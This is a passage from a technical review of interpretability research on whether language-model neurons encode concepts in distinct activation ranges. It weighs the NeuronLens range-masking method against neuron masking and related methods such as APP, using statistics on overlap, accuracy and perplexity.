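Here $F(x)$ is the fraction of activations at or below $x$ after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\Phi(x)$ is the same fraction for a standard normal distribution. With thousands of texts, a conventional significance test would reject normality over trivial deviations. The researchers therefore counted a distribution as normal for practical purposes if $D$ was below 0.1.

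| Dataset | Llama, average kurtosis | Llama, share passing | GPT-2, average kurtosis | GPT-2, share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.93 | 99.95% | 3.66 | 100% |
| SST2 | 3.59 | 99.9% | 3.20 | 100% |
| Emotions | 3.16 | 99.9% | 3.02 | 94.5% |
| AG-News | 3.41 | 99.95% | 3.21 | 99.2% |
| DBPedia-14 | 3.99 | 91.3% | 3.94 | 97.8% |

Average skewness was within 0.01 of zero everywhere, but this average is not very informative because right-skewed and left-skewed coordinates cancel out.

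The 10% tolerance is also very generous. A flat distribution would pass, because its largest gap is only about 0.06. Two equal humps whose centres are three of their own standard deviations apart would pass too. Haider and colleagues argue that activations in disconnected islands would have lowered the scores, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone would miss many such cases. Kurtosis is more informative, since it is 1.8 for the flat distribution and about 2 for the two humps. Averages above 3 therefore suggest that neither shape is common. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does exclude very lopsided distributions, such as an exponential one, where the gap is 0.16. Together, the measures make it likely that most coordinates have a single, fairly symmetrical hump for each class, often with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

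The researchers also looked at all 12 layers of GPT-2 on AG-News. Average kurtosis fell from 3.93 in the first layer to 3.21 in the last, and the share of distributions passing the test rose from 79% to 99%. In their plots, the four topics overlap heavily in the early layers and begin to separate around layers 5 and 6. But 95% of the distributions already passed in layer 2, so a coordinate can have a bell curve for every topic even when the curves overlap heavily.

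### Why a bell curve is weak evidence

Each coordinate of the residual stream is a sum of many contributions, and sums of many small, fairly independent contributions tend to be bell-shaped whatever the contributions represent. Suppose a coordinate adds up 100 contributions, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If one of the contributions is +1 on sports texts and −1 on all others, each group of texts still produces a bell curve. The centres are 2 apart, or about 0.2 standard deviations, so the coordinate is nearly useless for recognising sport. If that contribution were 20 times larger, the centres would be 4 standard deviations apart and the coordinate would be very good at recognising sport, but the curves would have the same shape.

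Geometry also gives a reason to expect bell curves. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) discusses a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about large sets of high-dimensional vectors that have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other. If we measure how far each vector extends in some direction, the results are close to normally distributed for most directions, regardless of any other structure in the data. The value of a hidden-state coordinate is a measurement of this kind.

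The theorem does not apply exactly to language models. Hidden-state vectors often point partly in a shared direction, so we would have to subtract their average first, and the coordinates of a model trained with Adam are not random directions. Meckes also points out that some projections look normal for reasons other than the theorem, and suggests checking whether a projection is closer to normal than the theorem alone would explain. A tolerance of 10% is much too coarse for this check.

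Activations can also follow a bell curve when the texts aren't sorted by concept. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the hidden states entering the blocks of Llama-3-8B were roughly normally distributed on general web text. *Expected Attention* (2025) found the same in several models, apart from a few extreme outliers, and Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* describes GPT-2's residual stream as nearly Gaussian with outliers.

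The normal curve is not a perfect fit. *Beyond Gaussian language model representations* compared many types of curve on sentences grouped by subject and style. In Pythia models, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fitted best 85% of the time. A logistic curve looks like a normal one with heavier tails and has a kurtosis of 4.2, not far from the values for DBPedia-14 above. However, this analysis pooled all the coordinates in a layer, and mixing narrow and wide normal curves produces heavy tails. The result is therefore only weak evidence that single coordinates are not normally distributed.

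Other researchers have treated a normal distribution as a sign that a neuron is *not* especially meaningful. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared models that differed only in their random starting weights, measuring the activity of their MLP neurons over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning that they were active on the same inputs in every model. These usually had a clear interpretation, such as a neuron that is active in medical texts. Their activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive, which gave strongly skewed distributions with high kurtosis, as we would expect from neurons that each detect one specific thing. The other neurons had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, as in a normal distribution.

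Haider and colleagues cite this work as a similar finding of Gaussian-like activations, but the similarity is limited. Gurnee and colleagues measured MLP neurons before the nonlinearity and did not sort the texts by concept, and the most interpretable neurons in their data were the least Gaussian. These neurons also matter to the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly worsens the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token, not across texts, so the kurtosis of 3 they expected from arbitrary axes is not evidence that a neuron's activations are Gaussian across texts.

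### How far apart the bands are

Whether we can tell two concepts apart from an activation depends on the distance between their means relative to the spread:

$$d = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean activations for the two concepts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which we can assume is the same for both. Haider and colleagues assign each concept the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$, which contains 98.8% of a normal distribution. Such a range is wide, so two concepts can have clearly different means while most activations for one still fall inside the range of the other. For two normal distributions, the numbers are as follows.

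| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Chance that a text from the higher concept has the higher activation | Area the two curves share | Second concept's activations inside the first concept's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 80% | 98% |
| 1 | 76% | 62% | 93% |
| 2 | 92% | 32% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 13% | 31% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 5% | 7% |

The means have to be about five standard deviations apart to get the overlap below 1%. Overlap matters for editing by range because an edit affects every text whose activation falls inside the range.

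In their abstract, Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal. They measured it using AUROC, the probability in the second column of the table, and sorted the results for every pair of concepts into four groups, from under 25% overlap to over 75%. AG-News has only six pairs of topics, so to get percentages as fine as theirs, they must have counted each pair once per coordinate. The two outer groups show how much the results vary.

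| Model | Dataset | Comparisons with under 25% overlap | Comparisons with over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG-News | 18% | 28% |

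"Minimal" is a fair description of the overlap for BERT on DBPedia-14 but a poor one for Llama on Emotions, where more than three quarters of the comparisons overlap by at least half. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the distributions partly overlap and that NeuronLens cannot completely separate the concepts. If the table covers all coordinates, the overlap may be lower for the salient ones, which overlap less than the others in the plots. But even a low overlap can leave many of the two concepts' activations in the same range. If 25% means the area shared by two normal curves, the means are 2.3 standard deviations apart, and 58% of the second concept's activations are still inside the first concept's range.

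Overlap was lower in the two models with extra training on these classes than in Llama, which had none. The models also differ in size and design, which could affect overlap, but the result suggests that some of the separation comes from training a model to sort texts into these classes. A general-purpose model may have less distinct bands for concepts it wasn't trained to separate.

When Haider and colleagues combined all the data for Llama, 43% of comparisons had under 25% overlap, a larger share than in any of the three datasets alone. The increase presumably comes from pairs of concepts in different datasets, such as anger and sports news. Texts from different datasets also differ in style and in the prompt around them, which could separate the activations even if the coordinate had nothing to do with anger or sport.

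Llama can combine many coordinates to classify texts correctly, even though the classes overlap so much in each one. If 100 coordinates each separate two classes by only half a standard deviation, and they vary independently, their sum separates the classes by five standard deviations. A simple cut-off on the sum would misclassify fewer than 1% of texts, although the classes overlap by 80% in each coordinate. Real coordinates are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but a model can still distinguish concepts without clear bands in any single coordinate.

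Two further comparisons would help to test the hypothesis, one with random directions and one with general text. Any direction in which the class averages differ will show a separate bell curve for each class, so bands in coordinate 500 are evidence about that coordinate only if they are clearer than those in a random mixture of coordinates. General text matters because AG-News covers only four topics, while a model also has to process recipes, contracts and computer code. Suppose 1% of all texts are about sport, and the sports range contains nearly all of them and 10% of the other texts. Then only about 9% of the texts in that range would be about sport.

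### Texts near the edges of a range

Haider and colleagues took ten texts from the bottom, middle and top of each concept's range to see what changes within it. They gave Gemini Pro, a Google language model, the texts, their position in the range and the class labels, and asked which class the texts shared and which words showed this.

The results for coordinate 1525 of Llama look orderly. Stories about computer chips fall in the middle of its science and technology range. Technology stories with a business element, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, are at the top, and stories that Gemini linked to sport and world news are at the bottom. For coordinate 2587, business news is in the middle of the range, with stories closer to technology at the top and stories closer to sport and world news at the bottom.

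Some of these links are weak. One "sport" text reports that altering a gene turned mice into "marathon racers". Another, headlined "Put Me in, Coach!", is about the handbag company Coach joining a stock-market index. Gemini had to choose from the dataset's own classes and was told each text's position, so it could find a pattern in almost any set. A better test would hide the position and include sets of random texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their human annotators.

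Even if the pattern is real, a smooth change of topic doesn't fit the idea of separate bands very well. If stories about the business of technology lie between stories about technology and stories about business, the coordinate may follow one graded quantity, such as how commercial a text is. We could describe that with a single label and a direction, while dividing the coordinate into ranges would impose boundaries it doesn't have.

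### Evidence from other neurons

Some MLP neurons change their meaning with the level of activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, studied Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They wrote an algorithm that builds prompts instead of searching a collection of texts. It repeatedly replaces single tokens in a 12-token prompt and keeps the changes that best balance high activation with plausible text.

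They ran it 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases related to examples, including "for example", "i.e.", the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Prompts that combined several such phrases reached almost 9, and the highest activations, about 10, came from prompts ending in "example" or "so for example". Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron below 5, so the label "example phrases" is accurate only for higher activations.

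This supports a weaker idea than the range hypothesis. The neuron has one clear meaning at its highest activations and an unsorted mixture at lower ones, and Thompson and colleagues did not find a second concept with its own range. Their algorithm was also built to find high activations, so it describes lower ones poorly. Not every neuron has one clear meaning even at its highest activations. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 responded most strongly to words like "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:", and to the word "depending".

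Gurnee and colleagues describe some universal neurons that respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter. The two levels are related, so one label with a note about strength would cover both. Skiing and dogs, the concepts that Oikarinen and Weng found at different levels of the image-network neuron, have much less in common.

No independent group appears to have repeated the NeuronLens measurements. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, where they tested whether different parts of an MLP neuron's activation range correspond to different categories of token. For each neuron in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation. They sorted these tokens into five groups by meaning, once with the model's own embeddings and once with GPT-4,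 and checked whether the groups had different activations.

Only 18% to 31% of neurons showed a significant difference, depending on the layer and the sorting method. Chance would produce about 5%, so there is some relationship, but in most neurons it is absent or too weak to detect. The groups with the highest and lowest averages were 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations apart. Part of that gap comes from picking the two extremes after seeing the results, since the highest and lowest of five random groups of 20 tokens would differ by about 0.5 standard deviations.

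Pichat and colleagues also found that the range between each group's lowest and highest activation contained, on average, 4.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the group itself. If meaning had no relation to activation, a group of 20 tokens would span about 92 of the 100 tokens, a ratio of 4.6. By this measure, the groups are about as mixed as random ones. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, also describes the groups as overlapping, with no separate segments of their own.

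The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, dividing the tokens into four equal groups by activation. Tokens in the top quarter were slightly more similar in meaning than those in the bottom quarter. In the first layer, their average similarity was 0.39 versus 0.35, where 1 means identical. Pichat and colleagues conclude that activation and meaning are weakly linked, and only at the very highest activations. This is closer to the "example" neuron than to a row of bands.

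These results do not refute the range hypothesis. The top 100 tokens cover a small part of a neuron's range, so examining them could have missed broad bands further down. Haider and colleagues also found heavy overlap in the early layers of GPT-2, and saw separate bands only from the middle of the model onwards. The two groups studied different kinds of neuron as well. A fairer test would cover later layers and the full activation range, in a model not specially trained on the categories.

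## How are activation ranges edited, and does this do less damage than removing neurons?

Neuron masking changes a neuron on every text, even texts unrelated to the concept being removed. NeuronLens changes a neuron only when its activation falls inside the range for that concept. Haider and colleagues conclude that this does substantially less damage to other concepts and to the model as a whole. Their experiments mostly support this, but the size of the benefit varies a lot. Prediction of ordinary text worsens far less than with neuron masking. Accuracy on other concepts usually drops less too, although in Llama it still drops a lot, and in a few tests it drops more than with neuron masking.

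### The procedure

NeuronLens requires texts already sorted by concept. Removing a concept $c$ from one layer of a model takes four steps.

1. Run the texts through the model and record the hidden-state vector at that layer.
2. Rank the coordinates for $c$, usually by mean absolute activation, and select the top 30% to 50%.
3. For each selected coordinate $j$, calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its activations on texts about $c$. Its range runs from $\mu_j - \tau\sigma_j$ to $\mu_j + \tau\sigma_j$, where $\tau$ is normally 2.5.
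4. When the model processes a new text, check each selected coordinate and change it only if its activation is inside the range:

$$\tilde{h}_j = \begin{cases} \phi(h_j) & \text{if } |h_j - \mu_j| \le \tau\sigma_j \\ h_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The simplest choice of $\phi$ is zero, which gives range masking. If $\tau$ is large enough, the range contains every activation and range masking becomes the same as neuron masking.

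The procedure checks each coordinate separately, without testing whether the text as a whole is about $c$. Suppose the edit covers 384 coordinates, half of GPT-2's total. On a typical sports text, about 379 of them would be inside their sports ranges and be set to zero. On a business text, perhaps 100 or 250 would. The edit would then remove only part of the business text's vector, which is a different kind of damage from removing the same coordinates every time.

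Setting activations to zero can push them far from their usual values, so Haider and colleagues also tried three other replacements:

$$\phi_{\text{damp}}(x) = \alpha x, \qquad \phi_{\text{mean}}(x) = m_j, \qquad \phi_{\text{adapt}}(x) = \beta\,\frac{|x - \mu_j|}{2.5\,\sigma_j}\,x$$

Dampening shrinks the activation by a constant factor $\alpha$, an idea from earlier research on reducing toxic text. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the description of the method but 0.125 in the table of results. Mean replacement replaces the activation with $m_j$, the coordinate's average activation on Wikipedia text.

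The researchers introduced adaptive dampening, which reduces activations most in the middle of the target concept's range. With their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, an activation exactly at the target's mean becomes zero, one at the edge of the range keeps half its value, and one just outside the range is unchanged. If the target's activations are normally distributed, those inside the range keep about 15% of their value on average. Activations for other concepts tend to be further from the target's mean, so they keep more.

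### A worked example

Suppose the activations of a coordinate are normally distributed with a mean of 6 on sports news and 4 on business news, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. We want to remove sport. With $\tau = 2.5$, the range runs from 3.5 to 8.5. It contains 99% of the sports activations, but also 69% of the business ones. If the business mean were 2 instead of 4, the range would contain only 7% of them. In general, if the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the share of the other concept's activations inside the range is

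$$\Phi(\tau - d) - \Phi(-\tau - d)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

We could also narrow the range. If the mean activation is 6 for sports and 4 for business, setting $\tau = 1$ gives a range from 5 to 7. This range contains only 16% of the business activations, but the share of sports activations it contains falls to 68%. When the means are this close, no value of $\tau$ gives a range that contains nearly all of the sports activations and almost none of the business ones.

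A one-sided range would also work better here than a symmetrical one. Zeroing every activation above 5 would affect 84% of the sports activations and the same 16% of the business ones. The range from 5 to 7 leaves activations above 7 unchanged, which are the clearest signs of sport. NeuronLens can't account for this because it calculates the range from the target's activations alone. Two-sided ranges make more sense for a coordinate where some concepts have higher activations than the target and others have lower ones.

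Adaptive dampening makes the edit more selective without moving the range's boundaries. With $\tau = 2.5$, the business activations inside the range would keep about 30% of their value on average, twice as much as the sports activations. The 31% of business activations outside the range would not change.

### Erasing topics and emotions

A perfect edit would make the model wrong on every text in the target class and leave all its other answers unchanged. Haider and colleagues tested each method by removing one class at a time and measuring accuracy on that class and on the others. They edited activations at the same point in the model where they had recorded them. They set $\tau$ to 2.5 so that range masking would damage the target class about as much as neuron masking does, which makes the side effects easier to compare. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged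 over the classes after excluding extreme values.

| Model | Dataset | Target, neuron masking | Target, range masking | Other classes, neuron masking | Other classes, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT | Emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
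| GPT-2 | Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Editing activation ranges came close to its intended effect in GPT-2 on DBPedia-14. When one category of article was removed, that category lost 78 points and the other 13 lost only 1.5, a tenth of what they lost with neuron masking.

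In Llama the improvement is larger in points, but the result is much worse. Before the edit, the model was right on every DBPedia text in the test. After range masking it was right on only about a third of the texts in the *other* categories. Someone who wanted to remove one category and keep the rest could not use either method at these settings. (The neuron-masking figure for Llama on Emotions is also higher than the 51 points in the comparison of ranking methods, presumably because the two experiments used different samples of texts.)

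In Llama, range masking had a larger advantage over removing neurons when the concepts overlapped less. It reduced the damage to other classes by 10 points on Emotions, where the overlap was greatest, 18 points on AG-News, and 25 points on DBPedia-14, where it was smallest. We would expect this if range masking works by leaving activations outside the target's range unchanged, but three datasets are too few to establish a trend.

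BERT's accuracy on the other classes hardly changed with either method. On Emotions, however, its average confidence on those classes (the probability it gives to the correct class) fell by 0.27 with neuron masking but only 0.07 with range masking. Neither method removed the DBPedia categories from BERT. The researchers suggest this is because fine-tuning spread the information over many redundant coordinates.

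#### Where the gain is small or reversed

Range masking makes little difference when there are only two classes. For Llama, accuracy on the opposite sentiment fell by 38.4 points with range masking and 39.4 with neuron removal on IMDB, and by 35.5 and 37.3 points on SST2. In BERT and GPT-2, accuracy on the opposite sentiment usually improved slightly with both methods. This is partly automatic, because a model that answers "positive" less often has to answer "negative" more often, and so gets more of the negative reviews right.

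In GPT-2 on AG-News, range masking reduced confidence on the remaining topics by an average of 0.22, compared with 0.16 for neuron masking. When the researchers removed world news or sport, range masking did less damage to the other topics by every measure. But when they removed science and technology, average confidence on the other three topics fell by 0.51 with range masking and only 0.04 with neuron masking, and accuracy fell by 8.0 points compared with 2.4. When they removed business news, confidence on the other topics fell by 0.31 with range masking and 0.13 with neuron masking.

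Changing fewer activations can do more harm, possibly because coordinates often cancel each other out. Suppose that on a sports text one coordinate adds 5 to the score for "sports" and another subtracts 5. Neuron masking sets both to zero, so the score stays the same. Range masking zeroes a coordinate only when its activation is inside its range, so if only the first is inside, the score falls by 5.

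### Effects on general text

Haider and colleagues also measured perplexity, because accuracy on the other 13 DBPedia categories shows little about whether the model can still write or answer questions. Llama's perplexity was 7.0 before editing, 12.2 with neuron masking and 7.9 with range masking. In effect, neuron masking adds about five equally likely tokens to the model's choice of next token, and range masking adds about one.

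This is the most consistent advantage of range masking in the study, and it appears with every type of replacement. Ordinary text often produces activations outside the ranges for a given news topic or article category, and the edit does not change them. Range masking therefore changes fewer activations in total, which could explain part of the benefit even if the ranges had no special connection to the concept.

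The researchers also tested Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. When they dampened whole coordinates for each of the 14 DBPedia categories, the score changed by between −4.5 and +2.0 points, with an average of −1.3. When they dampened only inside the ranges, it changed by between −1.5 and +3.5 points, with an average of +0.6. All the changes are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had about 200 questions and that the largest gain was seven questions. Weakening an article category is unlikely to make a model better at law or physics, so these gains are probably noise. The MMLU results are consistent with range editing being slightly safer, but they are much weaker evidence for it than the perplexity results.

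### Gentler replacements

The researchers tested all four replacements on 30% of the coordinates in Llama with DBPedia-14, so their effects can be compared there. The figures below are simple averages over the 14 categories, so the zeroing figures differ slightly from the averages above. Before the edits, the model's confidence on other categories was 0.56.

| Edit | Accuracy lost on target (points) | Accuracy lost on other categories (points) | Remaining confidence on other categories |
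|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, whole coordinate | 98.1 | 90.1 | 0.12 |
| Zero, inside range | 97.7 | 66.5 | 0.20 |
| Mean replacement, whole coordinate | 93.8 | 63.2 | 0.02 |
| Mean replacement, inside range | 93.6 | 41.0 | 0.07 |
| Dampening, whole coordinate | 70.8 | 31.8 | 0.29 |
| Dampening, inside range | 69.5 | 23.5 | 0.35 |
| Adaptive dampening, inside range | 69.4 | 19.1 | 0.42 |

Haider and colleagues describe adaptive dampening as the most effective technique. It does the least damage to the other categories, but it also removes the target less completely than zeroing or mean replacement. In an extreme case, category 7, adaptive dampening lowered accuracy on the target by only 24 points and on the other categories by 11. Mean replacement inside the range lowered them by about 99 and 27 points. After adaptive dampening, the model was still right about category 7 three times out of four,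 so the edit had not removed the concept, and its low collateral damage is not very impressive.

The fairest comparison is with ordinary dampening inside the same ranges. Using the distance from the mean lowers accuracy on the target by almost the same amount, but the other categories lose 19 points instead of 24, which is a modest improvement.

The table also helps to separate the benefit of using ranges from the benefit of a gentler edit. Dampening whole coordinates instead of zeroing them reduces the accuracy lost on the other categories by 58 points, but it also reduces the effect on the target by 27 points. Dampening only within the ranges reduces the loss on the other categories by another 8 points and barely weakens the effect on the target. The ranges make more difference to perplexity, which rose by an average of 3.2 with dampening of whole coordinates but by 0.7 with dampening inside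 the ranges.

Mean replacement does better than zeroing on accuracy, but it lowers the model's confidence on the other categories from 0.56 to 0.07, even when the edit is restricted to the ranges. The model can still count as right because accuracy depends on which answer has the highest probability, however low that is. When category 6 was the target, the average probability of the correct label fell from 0.81 to less than 0.01 in that category, yet the model was still right about 70% of the time. Judged by accuracy, the concept survived, but a user who sampled answers from the model would almost never see the correct label.

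Replacing whole coordinates with their mean activation also raised perplexity by 7 to 9 on DBPedia-14 and by 21 to 23 on AG-News. Replacing only the activations inside the ranges with the mean raised it by less than 0.7 on both datasets. The damage from replacing whole coordinates is surprising, since an average value seems less disruptive than zero. One possible explanation is that extreme activations on a few tokens pull a coordinate's average far from its usual value.

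Mean replacement also caused problems in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which compared it with zeroing in reward models, the models that score other models' answers during training. Mean replacement gave more variable results, so the researchers used zeroing in the rest of their experiments. The measured damage from an edit therefore depends on the replacement value as well as on which activations the edit changes.

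### Range width, number of coordinates and layer

The researchers tested 15 values of $\tau$ on GPT-2 and AG-News. Accuracy was about 94.5% on both the target topic and the other topics before the edit. The edit affected the target much less than in the main experiment, presumably because they edited fewer coordinates.

| $\tau$ | Accuracy on target | Accuracy on other topics | Confidence on other topics |
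|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 94.5% | 0.94 |
| 1.2 | 73.0% | 93.4% | 0.92 |
| 2.4 | 61.3% | 93.1% | 0.88 |
| 3.0 | 59.7% | 92.3% | 0.88 |
| 4.5 | 59.7% | 88.0% | 0.86 |

Widening the range beyond 3 standard deviations has no further effect on the target, because the range already contains 99.7% of a normal distribution, but the other topics lose another 4 points of accuracy. This supports the use of ranges well, since the extra edits only harm the other topics. It also shows that 2.5 standard deviations is a sensible width. But confidence on the other topics falls steadily from the narrowest range onwards, so no width removes the target without side effects.

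The advantage of range masking increases with the number of coordinates masked. In GPT-2, neuron masking began to destroy accuracy on other classes once it covered more than about half of the coordinates, while range masking remained fairly stable up to 100%. The comparison becomes less informative near 100%, because masking every neuron sets the whole vector to zero. The vector then contains no information about the text, so the model is bound to fail. Range masking still leaves every activation outside its range unchanged.

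The choice of layer matters more than any of these settings. Haider and colleagues repeated the experiment in all 12 layers of GPT-2, using 20% of the coordinates and the Emotions dataset. The changes in accuracy below are their results for some of the layers, averaged over the six emotions.

| Layer | Target, neuron masking | Target, range masking | Other emotions, neuron masking | Other emotions, range masking |
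|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −67.7 | −15.4 | −53.2 | −9.0 |
| 6 | −68.6 | −38.4 | −77.3 | −37.5 |
| 10 | −43.0 | −53.3 | −13.8 | −22.8 |
| 12 | −57.1 | −57.0 | −6.0 | −4.5 |

In layers 2 and 6, range masking did far less damage to the other emotions than removing neurons did, but it also had far less effect on the target. In layer 6, it hurt the target and the other emotions almost equally, so it was not selective. Bands for different concepts were only beginning to separate in that layer. In layer 10, range masking affected both the target and the other emotions more than removing neurons did.

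In layers 9 to 11, range masking reduced accuracy on the other emotions more than neuron masking did in 11 of the 18 cases. This suggests that the side effects don't depend only on how separate the bands are, because the researchers' plots show clearer bands in these layers than in the middle of the model. In layer 12, which they recommend, range masking has a large effect on the target emotion and does little harm to the others. But neuron masking does almost as well in that layer, with a difference of only 1.5 points.

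### Pronouns, punctuation, brackets and verbs

Haider and colleagues also tested narrower concepts than news topics and emotions, using normal next-token prediction instead of an artificial task in which the model names the category. They gave Llama the beginning of a sentence whose correct next token was, for example, "she", a question mark, an opening bracket or "does". For each concept they collected 500 examples, used 400 to rank the coordinates and calculate ranges, and tested the edit on the remaining 100.

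They first compared two rankings on pronouns. Zeroing the top 20% of coordinates by mean absolute activation reduced accuracy by 79 points on the target and 35 points on other pronouns, and raised perplexity by 8.9. With the probeless ranking, which compares averages between concepts, accuracy fell by 73 and 24 points, and perplexity rose by 2.0. They used the probeless ranking for the rest of these tests. The table shows averages over the concepts in each group.

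| Concepts | Accuracy lost on target, neuron / range masking | Accuracy lost on related concepts, neuron / range masking | Rise in perplexity, neuron / range masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 73 / 73 | 24 / 6 | 2.0 / 0.6 |
| Final punctuation | 72 / 66 | 46 / 14 | 1.5 / 0.3 |
| Opening brackets | 70 / 68 | 24 / 8 | 1.7 / 0.4 |
| Verb forms | 66 / 70 | 27 / 2 | 1.3 / 0.3 |

These are probably the best results for range masking in the study. Llama had no extra training on the concepts, both methods had a similar effect on the target, and range masking reduced the damage to related concepts by at least two thirds in every group. When the target was "they", neuron masking reduced accuracy by 50 points on "they" and 40 on other pronouns, while range masking reduced it by 61 and 9 points respectively.

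Unusual cases distort some of the averages. The average accuracy loss for verbs is so low because removing "does" by range masking raised accuracy on the other verb forms by 15 points. Without that case, the average loss would be about 8 points. The rise is a side effect, just as a loss would be, even though it makes the result look better. If the model often confuses "do" with "does", it will be right about "do" more often once it can no longer produce "does".

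With only 100 test examples per concept, differences of a few points also mean little. The brackets may differ in more than their shape. One example of "{" comes from mathematical typesetting code, so the coordinates could be responding to the code instead of the bracket.

The ranking comparison also raises the question of how much collateral damage comes from choosing the wrong neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one sense of a word, such as "match" or "light", but not to another, then replaced their activations with averages. For 53 words in GPT-2, this raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with the chosen sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Replacing the same number of neurons that did not distinguish the senses had little effect on either (−0.07 and +0.17).

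So an edit can be selective even if it changes neurons over their whole range, provided the neurons are well chosen. Range masking probably looks better in the main experiment partly because neuron masking started from a poor selection, which favoured coordinates that are large on every input. That can't be the whole explanation, because range masking still did much less damage in the tests with pronouns and punctuation, which used a more selective ranking.

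### Tests on other models

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with NeuronLens, is a larger comparison of editing methods. The researchers tested range masking on Google's Gemma-2-2B and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They edited the last layer, just before the model chooses a token. Besides news topics, emotions and article categories, they used parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and types of name, such as people and places.

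On Gemma, range masking damaged other concepts about as much as neuron masking did. It reduced their average accuracy on AG-News by 19.4 points, compared with 18.7 for neuron masking. The two methods were also within a point of each other on Emotions, DBPedia and names. Range masking had a noticeable benefit only for parts of speech, where the loss was 55 points instead of 59. On the DeepSeek model, it reduced the loss on AG-News from 17 points to 13, but the differences on the other datasets were at most 1.5 points.

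The benefit of range masking was again much clearer in perplexity. On Gemma, perplexity rose by 0.7 to 2.3 with range masking and by 11 to 24 with neuron masking, depending on the dataset. On the DeepSeek model, it rose by 0.4 to 1.3 with range masking and by 1.4 to 6.9 with neuron masking. Adaptive dampening raised perplexity even less, but as in the first study, it usually removed less of the target than range masking did. For Gemma on DBPedia, for instance, the target lost 24 points with adaptive dampening and 36 with range masking.

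Fereidouni and colleagues then addressed the weakness that the worked example shows, the fact that NeuronLens ignores the activations for other concepts. Their method is called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). For an activation $x$ of coordinate $j$, it calculates the probability that the text belongs to the target concept $c$, assuming that all $k$ concepts are equally common:

$$\pi_j(x) = \frac{f_{j,c}(x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} f_{j,m}(x)}, \qquad \tilde{x} = \big(1 - \pi_j(x)\big)\,x$$

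Here $f_{j,m}(x)$ is the density of concept $m$ at $x$, which is the height of its activation curve there. APP applies this to all coordinates in the layer, so it doesn't need a ranking, but it doesn't change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean.

In the example with sport at 6 and business at 4, an activation of 7 would keep only 2% of its value, because it almost certainly comes from a sports text. An activation of 5 is equally likely in sports and business texts, so it would keep half. An activation of 4 would keep 88%. Range masking with $\tau = 2.5$ would set all three to zero.

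APP is much more selective than range masking. With Gemma on AG-News, APP reduced accuracy by 36 points on the target topic and by less than 1 point on the other topics, while range masking reduced it by 28 points on the target and 19 on the others. In most other cases, APP had a weaker effect than range masking on both the target and everything else. With Gemma on DBPedia, for example, APP reduced accuracy by 13 points on the target category and 1 point on the others, compared with 36 and 19 for range masking.

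APP has an advantage in this test because the researchers calculated its probabilities from the same classes they then used to measure the damage. The formula protects only the concepts on its list. If recipes also produced activations around 7 on the coordinate in the example, APP would still treat those activations as sport and remove nearly all of their value.

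## What other descriptions cover more of what a neuron does?

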